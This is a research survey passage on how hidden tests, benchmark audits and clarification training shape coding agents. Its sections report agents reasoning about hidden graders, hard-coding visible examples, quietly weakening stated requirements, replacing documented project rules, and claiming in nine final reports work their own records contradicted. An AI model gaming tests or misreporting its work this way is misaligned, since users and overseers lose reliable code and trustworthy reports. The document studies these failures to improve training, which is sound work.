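OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* promises that a later model, GPT-5-Codex, produces higher-quality code without long instructions about style or cleanliness. Training on such preferences is appealing because users no longer have to state them in every prompt. But these accounts don't explain whether the preferences came from human reviewers, a judge model or accepted pull requests, or how much weight they had relative to the tests. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches from GPT-5 but not from codex-1 or GPT-5-Codex, so their verdict that GPT-5 wrote worse code than the Anthropic models doesn't show whether OpenAI's training for style worked.

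## Training tasks whose hidden tests ask for more than the instruction says

Most of the combined rewards described so far, and every correctness gate, rely on tests to decide whether code is correct. In training tasks built from old repositories, the tests often either reject good solutions over a detail that the instruction never mentioned or accept code with bugs.

### How the instruction and the tests come apart

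Developers build a repository task from an old change to a project. The issue describing the problem becomes the instruction. The tests that came with the fix determine the reward, and the agent doesn't see them.

The person who reported the issue didn't know what the fix would look like, while the person who wrote the tests already had it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that test writers usually wanted to keep the fix from breaking later, not to judge other people's solutions. The standard check runs the tests on the old code and the original fix, so it shows only that the original fix can earn the reward.

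One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The agent has to resolve an issue about making the diagrams show the types given in a program's type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent's code draws correct diagrams but its helper has a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

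Suppose a model makes eight attempts and all of them draw the right diagrams. One happens to include a suitable helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests require, and gets a reward of 1. The other seven use different names and get 0. The mean is 0.125, so the rewarded attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others −0.125. If the software also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. Training then makes one arbitrary name more likely and seven equally useful solutions less likely, which doesn't help the user because the name doesn't affect the diagrams. A correctness gate would make this worse, since the seven would also lose any credit for being readable or fast.

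Hidden tests in real training runs sometimes require details that the instruction leaves out. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the data library pandas that asks for a warning when someone uses an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't say how to word the warning, but a hidden test requires the developers' exact text. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. The two that passed used the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording was different.

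Sometimes the hidden tests require extra work rather than a particular wording. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the tests also cover a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked and received no reward. The only rewarded attempt did more than the issue asked. Training on many tasks like this could teach a model to make changes beyond the request, which maintainers dislike. FrontierCode's maintainers, for example, would reject a patch for changing unrelated files.

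A model may also guess an unstated requirement correctly because it remembers the original project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a version from around the date of the task's code had introduced the parameter, and decided to add it because "Hidden tests will check new behavior". Mismatched training tasks would reward a model for reasoning about the grader in this way, though this example doesn't prove that they taught GPT-5.2 to do so.

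### The Qwen Team's task filter

To remove such tasks from training, the Qwen Team built an agent that inspects each one. It can read the repository, run commands and see the tests, and in one version it also sees the original fix. It then answers two questions:

- Is the instruction clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt?
- Do the tests match the instruction, or are they stricter or more lenient?

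The team labelled a set of tasks by hand to evaluate the agent, and for some of them, a model has almost no chance of passing the tests by following the instruction. One instruction is only "do-while loop", but the tests also cover two unrelated operators. Another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. In a third task, the tests require an output message that contains the original developer's typo.

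The table shows how well several versions of the agent agreed with the human labels. Each version's verdict is a majority vote over three or five runs. If the scores are read as measuring how well the agent recognises good tasks, precision is the share of agent-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the agent also approved.

| Version | Clear instruction: precision | Recall | Matching tests: precision | Recall |
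|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| with examples | 100.0% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| with examples and the original fix | 100.0% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The agent recognises clear instructions well but has more trouble judging whether the tests match them. Even in the last version, about a quarter of the tasks it approved had mismatched tests. The percentages fit a set with only 47 well-matched tasks. If so, seeing the original fix led the agent to approve four more well-matched tasks and three more mismatched ones. An arbitrary requirement may look natural to the agent when it has just read the code that meets it.

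When the team had a Qwen3-Turbo model attempt a set of tasks several times, bad tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it solved often. So a task that a model never solves may be bad rather than difficult. Compared with training on unfiltered tasks, training on filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* presents this comparison only as training curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

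### Why dropping unsolved tasks is not enough

If bad tasks cluster among the ones the model never solves, a developer could drop all of those, which takes far less work than inspecting each task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks.

They first had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine each check in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the instruction but differed in the questionable detail, and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative that the model that wrote it judged reasonable.

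By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. That figure may be somewhat too high, because when two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspected flaws without seeing the verdicts, both confirmed only 33. In the sample used for training, 74% of the tasks that a 9B model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from an earlier project give similar figures, 61% and 21%. The researchers also repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instruction. The model then solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, and adding a single sentence raised one task from zero successes to seven.

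Yet the flawed tasks that the model never solves do little harm. Nearly all attempts at them during training get a reward of 0, so the model learns very little from them under GRPO. They made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups that produced an update. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, like the one with the pandas warning, made up 19.5% of the groups that produced an update, and dropping unsolved tasks removes none of them.

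The researchers trained the 9B model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests for wrong code | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks, although individual runs overlapped on both. Replacing the never-solved tasks helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Auditing may have helped by removing misleading rewards or by including hard tasks that the model could solve, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

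The Qwen Team's filter inspects the task itself, so it can catch flawed tasks that a model sometimes solves. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) instead keeps such tasks and labels their faults, such as "implicit naming", so that developers can leave those tasks out of early training.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Benchmarks built from old issues also have hidden tests that require more than the instruction says, even after careful screening. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. It later had at least six engineers audit each of 138 problems from the set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

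OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description left out. One such task, from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a change that fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. That is still enough to distort comparisons between the top models, since the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of these faults and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

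OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after auditing SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken. Engineers also reviewed the same 286 tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, prompts that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

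The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but in others the model must have supplied a detail it had no fair way to know.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results and any hidden requirements in their tests. Readers could then see which points a model might have earned by guessing.

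### Tests that accept wrong code

Tests can also be too lenient. In another pandas task, a model's patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's options. Zhang and colleagues audited a set of tasks and showed by running code that 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. They counted only patches that broke existing behaviour, so the true share is probably higher.

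*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tests whether a model gets worse when training rewards it for wrong programs. It uses MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5B model on 250 of the problems with GRPO, rewarding one copy for passing the original tests and a matched copy for passing the extra tests instead. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with the same random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 other problems.

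The version trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless. The reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. The lenient original tests therefore overstated the model's performance during training but did not measurably reduce what it learned.

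Some of this difference came from flaws in the stricter tests. About 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. The rest failed for reasons that included invalid inputs, time limits and extra tests that rejected correct code.

The small effect makes sense given how GRPO works. A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. An overly strict test, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of good solutions. Lenient tests are most dangerous when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any passing program. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes.

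These results come from small models and short problems, and a stronger model might learn to look for gaps in its tests. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which training stalled or collapsed because the verifier consistently accepted certain wrong answers. The evidence for repository tasks is mixed. Extra tests made no detectable difference to the 9B model, as the last row of the table above shows. However, those tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches. *Arctic-SWE* found a gain from stronger tests, though in single runs. Models also learn to pass tests through shortcuts, and monitoring reduced this in the Qwen Team's runs.

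### What clear functional tests require

For training, tests should pass every solution that does what the instruction asks and fail every solution that doesn't. Running them on the old code and the original fix checks only one wrong solution and one correct one. A developer also needs to run them on plausible wrong solutions and on correct solutions that differ from the original fix.

Every check should be based on the instruction or the visible code. The request for repeated email addresses specified the order of first appearance, so it is fair to test for `["b", "a"]`. Without that requirement, the same test would reject a program that returned the addresses alphabetically, which might suit the user just as well. The instruction should specify the order if it matters to the user; otherwise, the test should accept any order.

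*Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a task that asked for a program to accept a new text format, but whose tests also required it to convert text in the old format. After the benchmark's developers removed that requirement from the tests, three patches from Claude Opus passed without any change. An instruction can leave a choice open without harm as long as the tests don't depend on that choice. *TestJack* (2026) found unstated requirements in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks by writing additional tests, but in at least one of those tasks the official tests give the same result for both readings of the prompt.

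*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds these precautions into how it creates tasks. An agent removes a feature from an existing program, describes how the feature should behave and writes tests by running the original code. Each test records the requirement it covers. An agent then looks for checks that the description doesn't support, so a test may require the right type of error but not an exact message. If a check depends on a private function and has no substitute, the task is unusable. Finally, another agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewer looks for correct solutions that fail and wrong ones that pass.

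Training on 3,000 of these tasks gave better results than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones in all three evaluations. The filters also removed leaked solutions, unreliable environments and tasks that a strong model always or never solved, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from matching tests to descriptions.

However, if the instructions include every missing detail, the model gets no practice in noticing gaps and asking about them, which it will need to do because real users will keep leaving things out.

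## Guessing, asking and dropping requirements

A program can miss a user's wish because the user never stated it, because the user stated it ambiguously, or because the model weakened it. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the repeated email addresses in a list, in the order in which they first appear. The user doesn't mention speed, although the list has a million entries. The word "repeated" is ambiguous, because `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com` may or may not count as the same address. The user states the order clearly, but a model might still sort the addresses alphabetically, treating any consistent order as acceptable.

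These three failures need different remedies. The model can get a missing requirement only from the user or the project. It can resolve an ambiguous one by asking or by choosing the likelier reading. If a requirement is clear, the model only has to follow it. A benchmark's pass rate does not distinguish between these failures. They can also follow one another in what Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains more, and new misunderstandings appear.

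### Finding out what a client wants

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents discover missing requirements by asking questions. Its 100 tasks are based on projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. For as long as it chooses, it can question a second model that plays the client and knows the complete requirements. A third model checks each reply before the agent sees it. Once the agent stops asking, it has to build the software without further help.

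The conversation then continues in two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software, which counts as a success only if it passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers roughly five questions about what the client wants, and an incomplete answer earns half credit. Because the runs are separate, the questions can't reveal requirements to the agent that writes the code.

| Model | Software passes all tests | Clarification score |
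|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

For the two cheapest models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could find out. The figures are the shares of projects that passed all tests:

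| Model | No client | Client answers questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. With complete requirements, both models scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did by asking, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of such small differences. Even then, more than a quarter of the projects failed on average, so missing information wasn't the only difficulty.

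The agents failed mostly by asking too few questions. They could ask any number, but when they stopped, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Once the client had fully explained a requirement, agents gave a wrong answer about it only 2.8% to 6.4% of the time.

A model can explain a requirement correctly and still write code that violates it. In one project, GPT-5.6 Luna explained that malformed historical data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input into a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program never raised the error.

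Asking before coding also worked better than asking while coding. When the two cheaper models could mix questions with coding, their pass rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused outdated assumptions with the client's newer answers.

Real clients are harder to question than this simulated one, which can answer almost every relevant question. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage in the ranking.

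### Remembering a user from earlier sessions

An agent that has worked with a user before may not need to ask everything again. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that stores the user's past sessions, summarises each one and combines the summaries into a profile. The profile might include preferred libraries and a dislike of long exchanges. The coding agent can consult the second agent when an instruction is vague.

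To test this, the researchers derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions. They rewrote the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified as vague requests, which came from simulated users with these profiles. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 59.7% of the problems with the memory agent and 18.1% without it. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) Letting the coding agent search raw transcripts of old sessions was much less useful, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

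The size of the gain is surprising, because the old sessions concern other work and so shouldn't contain details of the bug, and the tests in SWE-bench don't check a developer's personal preferences. The memory most likely helped the agent get answers. Some of the simulated users answer only one question at a time, or refuse to reply if the agent asks too many, and the agent can learn this from a profile. If so, the gain came more from knowing how to question a user than from guessing what the user wants.

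Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks in their own work. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after editing them. Typical suggestions were to add tests for a new function or to keep an edit small, which are standing preferences that people tire of repeating. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the system helped developers get more done or produce better code.

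### Treating an instruction as evidence

Sometimes asking doesn't help, because the user doesn't know about the requirement either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that the payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying would charge the customer twice.

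Liu and colleagues argue that the agent should treat the instruction, the logs and the code as evidence of the outcome the owner wants. The owner wants each customer to pay once, but an agent that treats the instruction as the whole objective follows it exactly and causes double charges.

In 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. By inspecting the project, an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Investigation can therefore reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask, but the agent would still need to ask some.

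Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in software engineering and research to measure how well agents infer requirements. Each task has five requirements, all of which the agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and the simulated user doesn't know the rest. Eight frontier models had first-attempt completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these partial instructions than with instructions that contained every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. MiMo-v2.6-Pro did best with partial instructions, completing 28.1% of the tasks, compared with 81.3% with full instructions.

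The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told in the prompt to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to carry it out literally. Planning first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models that tried it, because they often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

After a failed submission, the simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and the agent could try again. With four attempts, the best model reached 62.5%. But agents often fixed the reported case and missed the general rule behind it. They failed to fix 40% of the reported requirements within the next two submissions, although the same models met 84% of these requirements when the instruction stated them explicitly.

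An audit of 100 failed runs found that the agents often had the evidence they needed. In 25 runs, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own. In 21, the agent never fixed a violation that showed up in a test it ran. In another 10, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

These tasks are harsher than ordinary work because their instructions deliberately omit most of the requirements. They could still be useful for training, and Liu and colleagues designed the software that creates them partly for that purpose. An agent can discover the double charge in the logs, so rewarding a model for meeting this unstated requirement teaches it to investigate. Flawed training tasks whose hidden tests require an unmentioned function name teach a model to guess instead, because nothing in the project reveals the name.

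Teaching models to look beyond the instruction risks teaching them to overrule it. In the payment example, the agent has good evidence that following the request literally would harm the owner, but agents also depart from instructions for much weaker reasons.

### Weakening a requirement the user stated

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe agents that consider a correct solution and then choose one that violates a stated requirement. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Three conditions define it:

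- The agent considers an option that meets the requirement.
- It commits to another option that doesn't.
- It accepts that option for a reason that doesn't follow from the task description.

The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to make the library keep an input's valid fields when other fields fail to convert. A method called `refine` should then use new data to repair the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. If field `a` is valid and field `b` has failed, new data containing both should change only `b`.

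The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered this, then noticed that a failed field with no new value would lose its original error message. It decided to merge the new data with the whole original input to keep those messages, although the task didn't ask for that. The merge lets the new data overwrite `a`. In its reasoning, the agent called the choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and reinterpreted the requirement to fit. The program failed 2 of 69 tests.

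Wang and Zhang found four kinds of reason for such choices. The table shows how often two models reported each kind across the 113 tasks in DeepSWE:

| Reason | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read in another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some of the situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

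The agents gave these reports before writing any code, and some were still undecided. The reports don't show how many requirements the finished programs would have violated. The researchers' question may also have prompted doubts that the agents would not otherwise have acted on.

That question is the first part of their remedy, SATISFIX. Just before the agent writes code, it gets a message that appears to come from the project's maintainers, who say they are considering changes to the task description. They ask where the agent has concluded that it could handle a requirement differently, what it chose and why. The agent then learns that the maintainers didn't send the message and that the task hasn't changed. It must list alternatives to each reported choice, check them against the description and decide again. In the cattrs task, the agent had weakened the requirement because of a conflict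 that didn't exist. This time it found a solution that kept the error messages without overwriting valid fields, and the program passed all 69 tests.

This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@1 on DeepSWE from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. The gain is about twice the standard deviation between runs. Self-Refine, a common method in which a model criticises and revises its own output, reached 46.24% and used three times as many input tokens as the unmodified agent.

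Most of the gain seems to depend on the role the message gives the agent. When the researchers asked directly whether the agent had departed from a requirement, the pass rate was 43.4%, the same as without any intervention. It was 47.8% with the maintainers' message alone and 49.6% with the message and the recheck. Each figure comes from a single run, where one task changes the pass rate by 0.9 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that an agent that has already accepted its choice doesn't regard it as an error to confess, but will mention it when advising someone how to improve the description.

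Rechecking doesn't always help. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more such choices, its pass rate was 44.4%, compared with 54.2% without the intervention. Its plan may have depended on those choices, so that reconsidering them all at once did more harm than good.

During training, the two failing tests would have given the weakened version a reward of 0. Without those tests, it would have earned a reward of 1, which would have reinforced the reasoning that led to it.

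#### High scores on the visible examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when the examples an agent can see cover only part of a written requirement. In its 25 tasks, a coding agent builds, extends or tunes another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the 20 building and extending tasks, the coding agent sees the full requirement and can test its work on two examples. Six hidden cases then check the result, including on points that the requirement states but the examples leave out.

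Eleven attempts to build an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had hard-coded the two examples. In a task to extend an existing product, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the examples and 28.3 on the hidden cases.

Ignored requirements explain only part of the gap. In the building tasks, 58% of the hidden runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. But the agents also neglected requirements after explicit reminders. In eight of its ten attempts to extend a product, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was told during development that it had violated a requirement, and its final version still violated it.

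If training had rewarded passing the visible examples, those eleven attempts would have scored very well. More examples wouldn't necessarily have solved this. In a test on two tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised scores on hidden cases by 34.3 and 29.3 points, but providing four brought no further improvement.

Users may not learn about the gap from the agent's report. In nine of 61 final reports on building and tuning tasks, the agent claimed results that its own records contradicted. It said the work was complete in all nine, and made no such claims in the reports where it admitted partial failure, so it would make sense to reward agents for saying which requirements they haven't met.

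### Training models to ask useful questions

Rewarding a model only for passing tests gives it no reason to ask questions, so researchers have begun to train models on vague requests, using simulated users who know the missing details.

#### Charging for difficult questions

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO. A language model made precise requests vague, and a simulated user answered questions from the original text. The reward for an attempt is

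$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{questions}} + R_{\text{preferences}} .$$

The middle term adds 0.05 if the user can use the original request to answer every question. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user, such as inspecting the code. The last term rewards following the user's preferences about the conversation, such as asking all questions at the beginning.

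Suppose an agent earns 0.6 for the task. Asking one unanswerable question lowers its reward to 0.5, while asking one that requires research instead lowers it to 0.1. The software limits the total reward to between 0 and 1 before calculating advantages. A failed attempt can't score below 0, however many bad questions the agent asked, so the penalties mainly distinguish between attempts that achieved something.

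In the coding part of the training, the agent only had to find the functions that needed changing. The task score below is F1, which penalises both missed functions and wrongly chosen ones. A session counts as low-effort if the user could answer every question easily, unless the agent guessed wrongly without asking.

| Training | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
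| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Full reward | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on the task alone made the model better at the task but worse at following the user's preferences. Adding the other reward terms barely lowered the task score. The agent also learned when to ask the user questions. It asked in all sessions with vague requests, up from half, but rarely when the request was precise. The two right-hand columns aren't independent measures, since the training rewarded the same things and used the same simulated user.

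The skill partly carried over to writing code. The success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on 100 vague requests from SWE-bench Verified, but fell from 55.8% to about 53% on the original, precise descriptions.

#### Rewarding the quality of each question

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI that only writes questions. A separate coding agent receives the answers and does the work. Running that agent for every set of questions would have made training too expensive, so the reward judges the questions themselves:

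$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{specific}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

The four terms measure whether the questions avoid repeating known information, fit the particular problem, are ones the user could answer, and concern details that tend to affect success. A set in which most questions repeat known information gets a reward of 0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the model could score well by asking an easy question that the request already answers, such as which exit code a build returned.

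On 250 problems with missing information, the coding agent succeeded as follows:

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability term | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Complete description | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, even though its reward has no explicit penalty per question. It asked about concrete errors more often than GPT-5 did. When a user complained about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI requested screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 asked about the internal typesetting code, which an ordinary user probably couldn't explain.

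Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context, but this can't be the full explanation. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, asked twice as many questions as that version of CLARITI, with almost the same share answerable, yet the agent solved 29.6% of the problems with its help.

#### Setting a budget

Fixed penalties are hard to choose, because a penalty that is too high silences the model and one that is too low lets it pester the user. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) instead gives a coding model a budget:

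$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_q] \le d .$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $C_q$ is the number of questions in a conversation and $d$ is the budget. The limit applies to the average over all training tasks, so the model can ask several questions about a vague request and none about a clear one. The method counts questions rather than messages, since the model could otherwise stay within the budget by putting many questions in one message.

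Training can also reward the decision to ask as soon as the model makes it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) does this in general question answering, with a reward at each turn for choosing whether to think, ask or answer. This helps to reward a useful question separately from a later mistake, which a single reward at the end can't do.

### Asking or choosing a sensible default

A question is worth asking if it saves more trouble than it causes. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's default is wrong, $L$ the cost of that mistake and $c$ the cost to the user of answering. If the answer would prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when

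$$p\,L > c .$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user wants to treat `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com` as one address, and that answering a question about it takes two minutes. If a wrong choice would take half an hour to repair, the expected repair time is six minutes, so the agent should ask. If the user could fix it in five minutes, the expected repair time is one minute, so the agent should choose a default and mention it in the final report. Charging customers twice does so much harm that even a small doubt justifies a question.

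The difficulty is estimating $p$ and $L$. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, partly by running code, and uses the earlier conversation to leave out questions the user no longer needs to answer. It requires no training. For the address function, the output is the same whether the code uses a `Counter` or a dictionary, so the agent can make that choice alone. Treating upper and lower case alike changes the output, so the agent may need to ask the user about it.

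Running code is less helpful for deciding what to ask the user about requirements such as readability and ease of change, because these do not show up in the code's behaviour. A memory of the user's past preferences, as in ToM-SWE, suits these choices better, because a developer's views on naming or comments seldom change between tasks.

Whether trained models get this balance right depends on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with their trained model, its untrained version and GPT-5 on 100 tasks. The trained model asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right 79% of the time. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5, which asked less but solved more problems.

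Participants still complained of excessive or generic questions, and the trained model asked them more high-effort questions than the other two models did. During training, such questions had remained rare by the simulated user's standard. The reward may also have encouraged too many questions, because it does not penalize those the simulated user can answer easily, even though they would still interrupt a real person.

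Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated users also tend to be unrealistically knowledgeable and compliant. They make mistakes too. In SWE-Clar, the supervising model sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and more than half of the rejected drafts contained errors. Without such a check, training would sometimes penalize an agent for following a wrong answer.

Early questions can also miss some requirements. In the Upwork projects behind SWE-Clar, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, and some clients may not have known about them until they saw a working version.
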